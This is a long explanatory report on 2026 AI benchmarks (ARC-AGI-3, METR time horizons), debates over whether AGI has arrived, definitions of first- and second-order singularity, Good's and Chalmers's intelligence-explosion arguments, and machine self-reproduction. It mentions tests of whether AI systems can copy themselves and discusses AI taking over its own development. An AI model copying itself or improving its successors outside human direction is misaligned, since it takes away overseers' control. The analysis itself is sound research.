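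The scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where only the notes it chose to write carried over between moves. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. In one set of adapter runs, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. GPT-6's place on the leaderboard reflects the adapter, and later models' places may too.

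The score with the adapter seems the fairer comparison for this test, because people also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, while Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools. The adapter score doesn't show that the model would remember the game next week, and Hendrycks and colleagues see heavy use of long contexts as a way of covering up for missing long-term memory.

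Some definitions, such as AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, also require AI to be cheaper than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. Human players received about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for roughly 1,470 attempts. GPT-6 would therefore fail the requirement on a task where it outplays people.

ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, and it accepts that this was wrong. It doesn't claim that GPT-6 is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Developers had known the format since March, and part of the rise may come from practice with similar games.

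### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a system becomes unreliable. The length is the time a human expert needs, however quickly the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Testers run a system on many tasks, mostly in software, and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

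P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is h, because its chance of success is one half when t = h. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the system succeeds at 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore 10 hours, a quarter of its horizon at 50%.

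METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The record was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

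In November, METR published harder tasks and new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

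The longest time horizons are the least certain. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates were twice the true times, a horizon that depended on them would also be about twice too long. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR described anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November tasks extend the range, but paying enough experts to spend weeks on each task is very expensive.

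The choice of tasks matters even more. A computer can check most programming tasks, so developers can train models on them by rewarding correct answers. The November update added work that requires judgment. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A one-week horizon therefore applies to a certain kind of work, and a manager shouldn't expect a model to succeed half the time on any week-long assignment.

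No particular time horizon counts as human-level, either. People carry out projects that last for years, though usually in teams and with many corrections along the way. A system with a one-month horizon would be impressive and might change the software industry, but METR's method includes no criterion for deciding whether it would be AGI.

### Would an employer accept the work?

Several people have proposed using employment or money as the test. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" suggested by Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it after a trial without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make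 $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues think this test is too narrow and worry that it would reward a system for pursuing profit at the expense of everything else.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

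This can be consistent with a time horizon of a week because the two measures have different requirements. A model reaches METR's horizon by succeeding half the time, but an employee who failed at half of all assignments would soon lose the job. Real work also tends to involve unstated expectations, like the ones Toner's colleague learned over months of managing a research centre's finances.

Epoch's result is strong evidence that high benchmark scores don't make a model a satisfactory employee. It is weaker evidence about how far the models fall short, because near misses and disasters both count as failures under a pass-or-fail standard. Epoch is also a single research organisation, and a company that mostly needed customer emails answered might have found the same models satisfactory.

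### Theorems and a humanoid robot

The most impressive results of 2026 came from mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the proof-checking language Lean verified the main result.

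*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

The right human baseline for the robot is unclear. Most adults are very good at moving their own bodies, but they might do badly at moving someone else's by typing commands. Even so, a system that fails four times in ten at controlling a body is far from being able to wire a house.

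The two results are relevant to different definitions of human-level AI. The proofs show that AI can surpass nearly all experts at one kind of intellectual work, and they come close to the Nobel-calibre discovery on Marcus and Brundage's list. They rule out any definition that treats original research as the one thing machines can't do. They hardly affect definitions that require breadth, because a system that proves theorems could still be unable to run an office.

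The robot result matters for definitions that include physical work, such as Nilsson's employment test, AI Impacts' HLMI and the harder Metaculus question with its model car. It is irrelevant to the definitions of AGI used by LEAP and by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leave out physical skill, and it matters little to the levels of AGI, which treat physical skill as optional. It has some bearing on DeepMind's newer framework, which includes movement as part of the generation faculty. People could accept both results without changing their minds about whether AGI is close or far away.

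*Cognitive Dark Matter* attributes the contrast to slow progress where training data or good ways to score answers are scarce, which is close to Toner's account of uneven ability. Mathematics has a vast written record and proofs that a computer can check. People leave almost no written record of how they keep their balance or notice that they are about to drop something, because they do it without thinking. The explanation also fits METR's results on judgment, though it was partly designed to fit a pattern that was already well known.

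### Has AI already reached human level?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in Nature in February 2026, answers yes. Its four writers work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. According to Johnson of UC San Diego, Nature invited the comment, which followed a year of discussion among the four.

They start by assuming that people have general intelligence. People have it to different degrees and in different forms, and nobody is good at everything, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine be. Today's best models do many of the things we regard as intelligent in people, across many subjects. They think Alan Turing would have been satisfied, and they accuse sceptics of moving to a new objection each time AI overcomes the last one. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*,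 they conclude that, once we make fair comparisons, some artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

One reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), disputes some details but objects more to the question itself. It points out that Chen and colleagues begin with "general intelligence" and slip into talking about "artificial general intelligence". This matters because the two terms are used differently. Ordinary people have general intelligence, even if they would make poor lawyers. AGI is a threshold used in forecasts, contracts and bills, many of which set it far above what an ordinary person can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which no single person could do.

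In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argues from what models can't do. He notes that frontier models did worse than children at the video game Pokémon, and he mentions harder tasks such as doing novel research or leading a company. He also cites GPT-5's score of 57%. Parts of this case are now out of date. GPT-6 learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and a disproof of a conjecture from 1946 is novel research. Leading a company is a better example, since it depends on judgment and the results may take years to appear.

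Fletcher and Khan make a more general objection. They report that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some models may have reached a kind of AGI, because Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top engineers. They reply that matching people in one field is evidence of specialised skill under well-defined conditions. They want to see a system cope with conflicting goals and unclear rules in situations nobody prepared it for. This is a fair answer to an argument from coding alone, but it is weaker against Chen and colleagues, who argue from the range of things a single model can do.

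The two sides mostly agree about what the models can do, but they disagree about whether a serious weakness disqualifies a system. Memory shows why both positions are reasonable. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form new long-term memories, and would score close to zero in the domain where GPT-5 scored zero. Nobody would say that this person lacked general intelligence, but few employers could give them a job that took several months to learn. Chen and colleagues ask whether the system is intelligent in the sense that the person with amnesia is, and by that standard their answer is probably right. Forecasters and employers usually want to know whether the system could do such a job.

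## First-order and second-order singularity

Designing better AI matters far more for the singularity than any other job. A system might match people at ordinary work for years without contributing much to its successors, while another might excel at AI research but be very bad at running an office.

### The two definitions

Let A be the ability of the best AI system at a task, and H the human level at the same task. A first-order singularity occurs when A is at least as high as H for every intellectual task on a stated list. Anyone who claims this has happened must say which people H describes and when they lived, because people with better tools can do more. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then using it.

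A second-order singularity occurs when AI produces and improves further AI without human labour, so that the growth of A comes to depend on A itself. Taken literally, "without human labour" rules out people working in chip factories and power stations. Most writers mean only that AI does all the research and engineering, while people may still supply the hardware. The classic arguments for an intelligence explosion need only this weaker condition.

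A definition of the second-order singularity as the point where dA/dt (the rate at which A rises) starts to increase with A would depend on how one measures ability. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same objection to claims of exponential growth in intelligence. Suppose AI doubles its own ability every year. On an ordinary scale, the yearly gain increases with A. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling adds one point, the gain is always one point a year, so growth no longer seems to depend on A.

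Asking whether the AI's own ability affects progress avoids this problem. Suppose a laboratory run entirely by AI had to do its research with last year's system instead of this year's. If its next system would be worse or take longer to build, progress depends on the AI's own ability, regardless of the scale used.

The terms "first-order singularity" and "second-order singularity" are not established, and no published work appears to use them as a pair in this sense. They could also mislead mathematicians, who would say that 1/x has a pole of order one and 1/x² has a pole of order two. The second-order singularity does not have to come later, despite its name.

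AISafety.info's *What are the differences between a singularity* notes that writers have used the word "singularity" inconsistently and that it has largely gone out of use in AI alignment. A common alternative is "takeoff", which GreaterWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines as the process by which AGI goes from some threshold, often the human level, to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation.

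### Related distinctions

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) has the closest published counterpart to the distinction between first-order and second-order singularities. It defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. A strong singularity guarantees a weak one, because intelligence that approaches infinity must pass the human level. A second-order singularity, however, doesn't guarantee that AI will pass the human level, because AI could improve itself for ten generations and then level off below it.

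Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, treat AGI as a necessary condition for the singularity and add two more, that the system can be copied and that people find out about it. They consider both easy to satisfy, since John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself, and nobody could keep the system secret for long. None of the three conditions requires the machines to improve, so a world with a billion copies of one AGI and no better machine would meet them all.

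The same paper puts the probability of AGI at 83%, but this figure is much less informative than it looks. It is the average of the probabilities for nine abilities, such as creativity and taking the initiative, and the paper's starting values are subjective. If AGI needs all nine and they are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives about 14%.

Other definitions combine the two orders. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) requires machines to exceed human intelligence and to improve themselves repeatedly. It attributes this definition to Vinge, although Vinge's essay leaves it unclear which of the two is essential. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the singularity as the idea that human-level AI systems would be able to develop superintelligent ones. This makes the second order look like a consequence of the first,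 a claim that needs an argument.

Here is how several definitions treat the two conditions, including the three schools of thought that Yudkowsky identified.

| Definition of the singularity | Must AI reach the human level? | Must AI improve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's "accelerating change" school | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's "event horizon" school | Yes, and pass it | No |
| Yudkowsky's "intelligence explosion" school | Yes, in Good's version | Yes |
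| Weak singularity (Kendiukhov) | Yes, and pass it | No |
| Strong singularity (Kendiukhov) | Yes, on the way to infinity | Not by definition |
| Lara and colleagues | Yes | No, copying is enough |
| Rosenbloom's "intelligence singularity" | Yes, and pass it | Yes |
| *The Singularity May Never Be Near* | Not at the start | Yes |
| *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) | No | No |

The last of these defines the singularity as a period when major breakthroughs come in quick succession and change the human condition within a person's lifetime. The paper presents AI-driven research as the most likely cause, but its definition would also cover a burst of discoveries made by people.

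In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against something much more ambitious than a second-order singularity. Following Ammon Eden and colleagues, he takes a singularity hypothesis to be a claim that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he attacks, the quantity is the general intelligence of machines, and the acceleration lasts until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A second-order singularity might produce only a few rounds of improvement before the gains dwindle. So even if Thorstad is right that the hypothesis is implausible, AI may still take over its own development.

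### Four possible worlds

The easiest way to see whether either order implies the other is to look for a world that has one without the other.

| Case | First order? | Second order? |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches professionals at everything, but each copy costs $1 billion a year | Yes | No |
| AI does all AI research but fails at many other intellectual tasks | No | Yes |
| Cheap AI matches professionals at everything and does all AI research | Yes | Yes |
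| AI helps human researchers but can't replace them, and fails at many other tasks | No | No |

In the first case, the system can do AI research, among other tasks. But a company that ran a single copy would gain one competent researcher for $1 billion a year and would do far better to hire people, so AI progress would continue as before.

This situation would probably not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and about $15,000 in eight. Even if the system became cheap, a law or company policy might still keep it out of AI research.

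Depending on the choice of human baseline, AI can also reach one order without the other. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The median human has never trained a neural network and would need years of study to do it well. A system that matched this person at everything would be human-level in one reasonable sense, but it would be useless as an AI researcher, even if it were free.

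The second case is stranger because AI research is broad and includes choosing problems, writing code, planning experiments, noticing when a result is suspiciously good, and deciding what to try next. A system that could do all this without help would already be fairly general. It could still be poor at contract law or negotiating with clients, which would rule out a first-order singularity.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the best reason to take this case seriously. He shows that the argument for an explosion doesn't depend on the idea of general intelligence. It needs only an ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it can create systems with even more. Programming is a plausible example. He adds that the process could in principle start in a system far below the human level overall, though he is unsure whether any such system will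 exist. Nobody had built his theoretical example, the "Gödel machine", when he wrote.

Many abilities don't amplify themselves. AlphaZero became better at Go than any earlier program by playing against itself, and Lara and colleagues count this as AI improving itself. But being good at Go does not help a program design a better Go program, so the improvement is limited to playing the game.

An explosion in programming ability might likewise occur without comparable growth in other abilities, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. He replies that a system with no talent for a field such as science might still be good at creating systems that have it. The second case could therefore turn into the third if an AI that excelled at designing AI went on to design a general one.

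In the third case, a company might run 50,000 copies of its AI on AI research and have each generation build the next. This would be both a first-order and a second-order singularity, but it would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each generation could be only slightly better than the last or take longer to build.

The fourth case can still involve rapid change. If AI wrote most of the code and people chose the experiments, AI might progress twice as fast as before. The philosopher Toby Ord would count this as recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. His early examples include AI that found a more efficient way to multiply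 matrices. A second-order singularity is a much narrower idea, so evidence of recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense does not show that one has begun.

Neither singularity implies the other. The first-order singularity leads to the second-order one if the human baseline is high enough to include good AI researchers, copies are cheap, there is enough computing power for experiments, and someone sets the AI to work. The second leads to the first if the process doesn't stall too early and if being good at designing AI leads to the other abilities. These conditions may well hold, but that depends on economics, technology and human choices, not on how the two singularities are defined.

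### Good's argument, step by step

Most later writers trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The core of the argument is only three sentences long, which Chalmers quotes in full. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
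2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design a machine better than itself.
6. The same is true of the better machine and of each of its successors.
7. Each machine does in fact design a better one.
8. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

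Good stated the beginning and end of the argument. Chalmers supplies the fourth and seventh steps, and Ord observes that the repetition in the sixth step is only implicit in Good's original. Good evidently believed in the repetition, since he wrote in his abstract that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines".

The first three steps are hard to fault. The second treats designing a machine as intellectual work, which it surely is, even if it also takes a workshop. The gap is between the third step and the fifth. The third compares the machine with any one person, but the "people" in the fourth are a whole research field with decades of published work and expensive equipment.

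Suppose 20,000 people work on the most advanced AI, and one machine can do the work of ten of them. The machine is far better than any person, but it adds only 0.05% to the field's labour. The field could still design a better machine than this one could by itself.

Copying is the obvious answer, since 2,000 copies would do as much work as the whole field. Genewein and colleagues note that people can also pause and restart copies as needed, that copies can share their experience directly, and that a copy can include everything the original has learned. In a human field, every new member has to train almost from scratch.

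It's less clear that 2,000 copies of one researcher are as good as 20,000 different people. Copies may share blind spots, so a mistake that one misses will probably get past the rest. Kendiukhov cites a finding that a diverse group of problem solvers can beat a group of individually better ones, although he uses it to argue that people and AI together might start an explosion early. Training copies in different specialities would help. Even so, outperforming any one person is a very different standard from outperforming the whole field. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for something like the second standard, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

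Good assumed more than his argument needed. Human researchers build better AI every year without being superhuman, and a group of AI systems that merely equalled the whole field could presumably do the same, even without human help. The argument requires only that the systems match the field at AI research, not that they also surpass everyone at other activities, such as composing music.

Good's argument also assumes that design is only thinking. AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and experiments need chips. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for results, a researcher who thought infinitely fast would finish it only twice as quickly. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can speed up and the rest can't, the algorithm gets at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power supplies,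 and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

The shortage of computing power is a good reason to doubt that an explosion would take days, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could take over the research. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments and so need fewer of them. They might also find ways to do more with the same chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have recently cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year, and they attribute most of this to many small changes. AI could probably find changes of that kind with a fixed stock of hardware, at least for a while.

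### Can the step repeat?

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument with three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers then argues from three premises:

- There will be AI, within centuries.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
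- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

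The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If they use machine learning, they can probably improve the learning method or train for longer. If they simulate a brain, a more accurate simulation reproduces the same person in finer detail but doesn't make that person cleverer. In either case, the AI need not do any of the research. Only the third premise requires the second-order process, and Chalmers uses Good's argument to support it.

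Chalmers supports the third premise with a "proportionality thesis", which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, it takes 49 generations to become a hundred times more intelligent. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but finds the proportionality thesis plausible. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average human, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance.

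Thorstad objects to this example on two grounds. First, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee greater design ability. This is a problem for Chalmers, whose AI+ is more intelligent than any human by some general measure, but not for Good, who defined his machine as better at every intellectual activity, including design.

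Thorstad's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. At best, the example shows that one step in a series worked, and the explosion needs dozens in a row. Chalmers could reply that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, for about as many generations as superintelligence requires. But a single case from the 1940s hardly supports even this more modest claim.

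Thorstad's argument is stronger on this point. Good and Chalmers show that a machine better than the whole field at AI research could produce at least one improvement that people could not, but they don't show how many more would follow. That depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find compared with how quickly the researchers improve, and we can't learn either rate by analyzing the word "intelligence".

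Another assumption is that each machine will actually build its successor. Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for whatever stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Defeaters can be circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motives. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might conclude that a more intelligent successor would be against its interests. He thinks motives are the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen.

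When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Their reasoning assumes that the two countries can't agree to stop together. If they could, the seventh step of Good's argument would be the easiest to block, because blocking it requires no discovery about the limits of intelligence.

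### Why the human level?

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the objection that the human level of intelligence may not be special, although believers in the singularity tend to expect a critical threshold somewhere near it. Evolution stopped at that level for reasons unrelated to computers, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if runaway improvement became possible at exactly the same point.

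The best reason to treat human level as a special threshold is that people build AI now. Progress depends on them as long as AI is worse than they are at every part of the work, but no longer does once AI can do all of it as well as they can. Similarly, the wage of a human weaver was a special number for the makers of the first power looms because human weavers did the work at the time.

This answer supports a narrower threshold than human-level AI in general, namely the ability of AI researchers, working together, at the tasks of AI research. A system could reach this threshold while still below human level at many other things, as in the second of the four cases. It could also match the average person at everything and still fall far short of the threshold.

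The same review mentions the "fast-thinking dog" argument, which holds that speed alone may not lead to superintelligence because a dog with a faster brain would still never beat a decent human at chess. The review replies that an AGI may think up to a million times faster than a human, and may also represent problems better. At that speed, a year of human thought would take about half a minute. In any case, the analogy is weak once AI has reached the level of human researchers, because they, unlike dogs, have already shown that their kind of thinking can produce better AI.

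Rosenbloom suspects that there isn't enough room above the human level for intelligence to keep growing exponentially, and that machines might get only a few degrees beyond us. If so, a second-order singularity might begin and end near the human level. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had reached the ceiling so recently. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau near the human level is unlikely, particularly for large groups of AI systems working together. Even a modest improvement in each system could matter a great deal if there were millions of them.

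### Would human-level AI be a milestone?

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues describe this possibility, AGI would have profound effects, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt without great disruption. On this view, the arrival of AGI would not be a date after which everything is different.

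There is a good case that human-level AI would take time to change organisations after it became available. A hospital would have to test the system, connect it to its records, settle who was liable for mistakes, and persuade doctors to use it. Other organisations would have their own delays. People will also disagree about when human-level AI arrived, because definitions of AGI differ.

The argument is weaker against a second-order singularity. An AI company both makes the technology and uses it, so it can put a new system to work on AI research right away, without waiting for the legal review a hospital would need. AI might then spread slowly through the economy while advancing very fast inside a few laboratories.

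The final stage of automation could also matter more than the earlier ones. If people still do a tenth of the work in AI research, and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times faster. If people do a hundredth, it can go at most a hundred times faster. If they do none, this limit disappears, although research must still wait for chips and experiments. Going from 99% to 100% automation would therefore remove only a little human work but might speed up research a lot. This is the best reason to regard the second-order singularity as a milestone even if human-level AI is not one.

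The moment AI reaches human level might be hard to notice at the time. In Kendiukhov's model, which crudely measures AI by processor performance, ability doubles every eighteen months while human engineers do the work. Once AI is as good as the engineers, it replaces them, and the rate of progress then depends on its own ability. The rate doesn't change on the day of the handover, because the AI is exactly as good as the engineers it replaces. A year later, AI is 1.9 times as able as a human, compared with 1.6 times if human engineers had stayed in charge, and an observer might easily attribute the difference to a good year. After two years it is about 13 times as able, compared with 2.5 times, and the curve goes to infinity about two months after that. No real system could follow the curve to the end, but even a model this extreme has no jump at the human level.

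Feedback could also work more slowly and through the wider economy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that AI able to do a worker's job could start several feedback loops that could transform the world even without superintelligence. The loops might take five to twenty years instead of a few months. That would be slow enough for people to notice and respond, but still much faster than the industrial revolution.

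Genewein and colleagues doubt that human-level AI would bring a single step change. They think there may instead be a series of transformations as AI leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, very large groups of cooperating systems, and recursive improvement. The routes can operate at the same time. The first three don't require AI to improve itself, so AI could go far beyond the human level while people were still directing the research.

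They deliberately avoid saying how fast this would happen. AI may speed up research while the remaining problems get harder, and both effects can grow exponentially. The outcome then depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is very hard to measure early on. They recommend tracking how much AI research AI is doing, since this would require few resources and could improve forecasts considerably.

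## What it would take for AI to reproduce itself

AI could make more AI in three ways. It could copy a trained model's files onto other computers, train a new model, or build the chips, power stations, factories and robots that all models depend on. These differ mainly in how much has to exist already.

| | What must already exist | What people still do if AI does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | The model, and computers to run it on | Research, and making and running the hardware |
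| Training a successor | Computers, power and data | Making and running the hardware |
| Reproducing the physical base | Raw materials and a source of energy | Nothing |

A second-order singularity in the usual, looser sense requires only that AI train its successors, but in the literal sense AI must also reproduce the physical infrastructure it depends on.

### Von Neumann's machine

No number of cars will ever build a factory like the one that made them. Examples like this have persuaded some people that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) calls this supposed rule "necessary degeneracy".

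John von Neumann took up the problem of self-reproduction in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* describes his search for a threshold of complexity above which machines can reproduce themselves, and perhaps make something more complex, instead of making only simpler machines.

An old objection is that a machine would need a description of itself to work from. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's design avoids this with four parts, three of which *From Idea to Reality* calls the building, copying and control units:

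- The constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine.
- The copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
- The controller runs the other two in the right order.
- The description is a tape that encodes the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The constructor follows the instructions on the tape to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and the copier then adds a duplicate of the tape. Because the machine copies the tape directly, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for their descendants.

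Von Neumann imagined a self-reproducing machine floating in a large container with a practically unlimited supply of parts, which it picked up and joined together. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he warned that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. But if the parts are single atoms, the designer has too much detail to handle.

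Von Neumann also worked out a rigorous version on a grid of squares, each with 29 possible states. It shows that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but not that anyone could build such a machine from ore and sunlight. He left mostly open whether each generation could be better than the last.

### One model, millions of workers

Copying an AI model is a small final step in reproduction, because the data centre already has nearly everything the new copy needs except the files. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves.

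Cheap copying matters a great deal even if AI never builds a chip, because a company pays to train a model once and can then run many copies. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's chips could have supported about seven million AI workers in 2025, each as able as GPT-5. GPT-5 could not do a researcher's job, but seven million copies of a model that could would outnumber the people working on frontier AI, probably fewer than 10,000, by at least 700 to one.

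Computing power limits the number of copies. Once every chip is busy, starting another copy only slows down the rest. Roughly half of AI chips run models and half train them, so a company could about double its AI workforce by stopping training, but then it couldn't develop a successor model. To go further, it needs more chips or more efficient models. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of models a given set of chips can run has been tripling every year. Three years of such progress would turn 10 million AI workers into 270 million without any new chips.

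### Training a successor

Unlike a copy, a successor can be better than the original. To train a successor without human researchers, AI would have to prepare the data, choose the training method, run experiments, find out why some failed, and judge whether the new model was an improvement. People would still make the chips and supply the electricity.

Von Neumann's question about degeneracy applies in practice to AI models. A model can easily produce another by training a smaller model to imitate it, but the imitator is usually somewhat worse, so a long series of imitators would degenerate. To improve on its predecessor, a system has to add something the predecessor lacked, such as a better method, more computing power, or checked data.

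### Closure

A system's closure is the share of what it needs to reproduce itself that it can make on its own. Suppose a group of factories makes 95% of the value of each new factory and imports the other 5%. If the group can import at most M worth of goods a year, its yearly output Y can't exceed 20M, because 0.05Y can't exceed M.

If M is $1 billion and closure is 95%, output stops growing at $20 billion a year. Factories that started at $1 billion and doubled their output every year would reach this limit in a little over four years. Raising closure to 99% would raise the limit to $100 billion, but at the same pace this would add only about 2.3 years of growth. Only full closure or growing imports would allow growth to continue. If imports grew by 10% a year, output could eventually grow by only 10% a year, however quickly the factories could otherwise copy themselves.

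Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three kinds of closure that a self-reproducing system needs: matter closure (it can make all its materials and parts), energy closure (it can power the work) and information closure (it can control the work). The system must also make enough of everything, and quickly enough. A factory that can make all its own machines will still eventually stop if they wear out in one year and take two years to replace.

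### A factory on the Moon

Freitas and Gilbreath's book reports the classic engineering study of closure, from a NASA summer programme in 1980. The team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory to land on the Moon. Robots would pave a site and mine the soil around it. Other machines would extract chemical elements from the soil, turn them into parts, and assemble the parts into more machines, all under a roof of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the seed would make its own weight in machinery every working year.

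If each factory built only its own replica, there would be 131,072 factories after 18 working years, producing a total of 13 million tons a year. If all the factories worked together on each new one, the output would be about 3.7 billion tons a year, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time. The result therefore changes about 280-fold depending on how the factories cooperate, so such totals are better as illustrations of exponential growth than as forecasts.

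The main difficulty was closure, the factory's ability to make all its own parts. If the factory can't make a part, the designers must add a machine that can, and that machine may contain other parts the factory can't make. The list of missing parts grows forever if each one adds an average of one or more new parts, but if each adds an average of half a new part, a list of 1,000 grows to 2,000 and stops. The team argued that full closure must be possible because the world's industry already makes all its own machines, though with people's help. Nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

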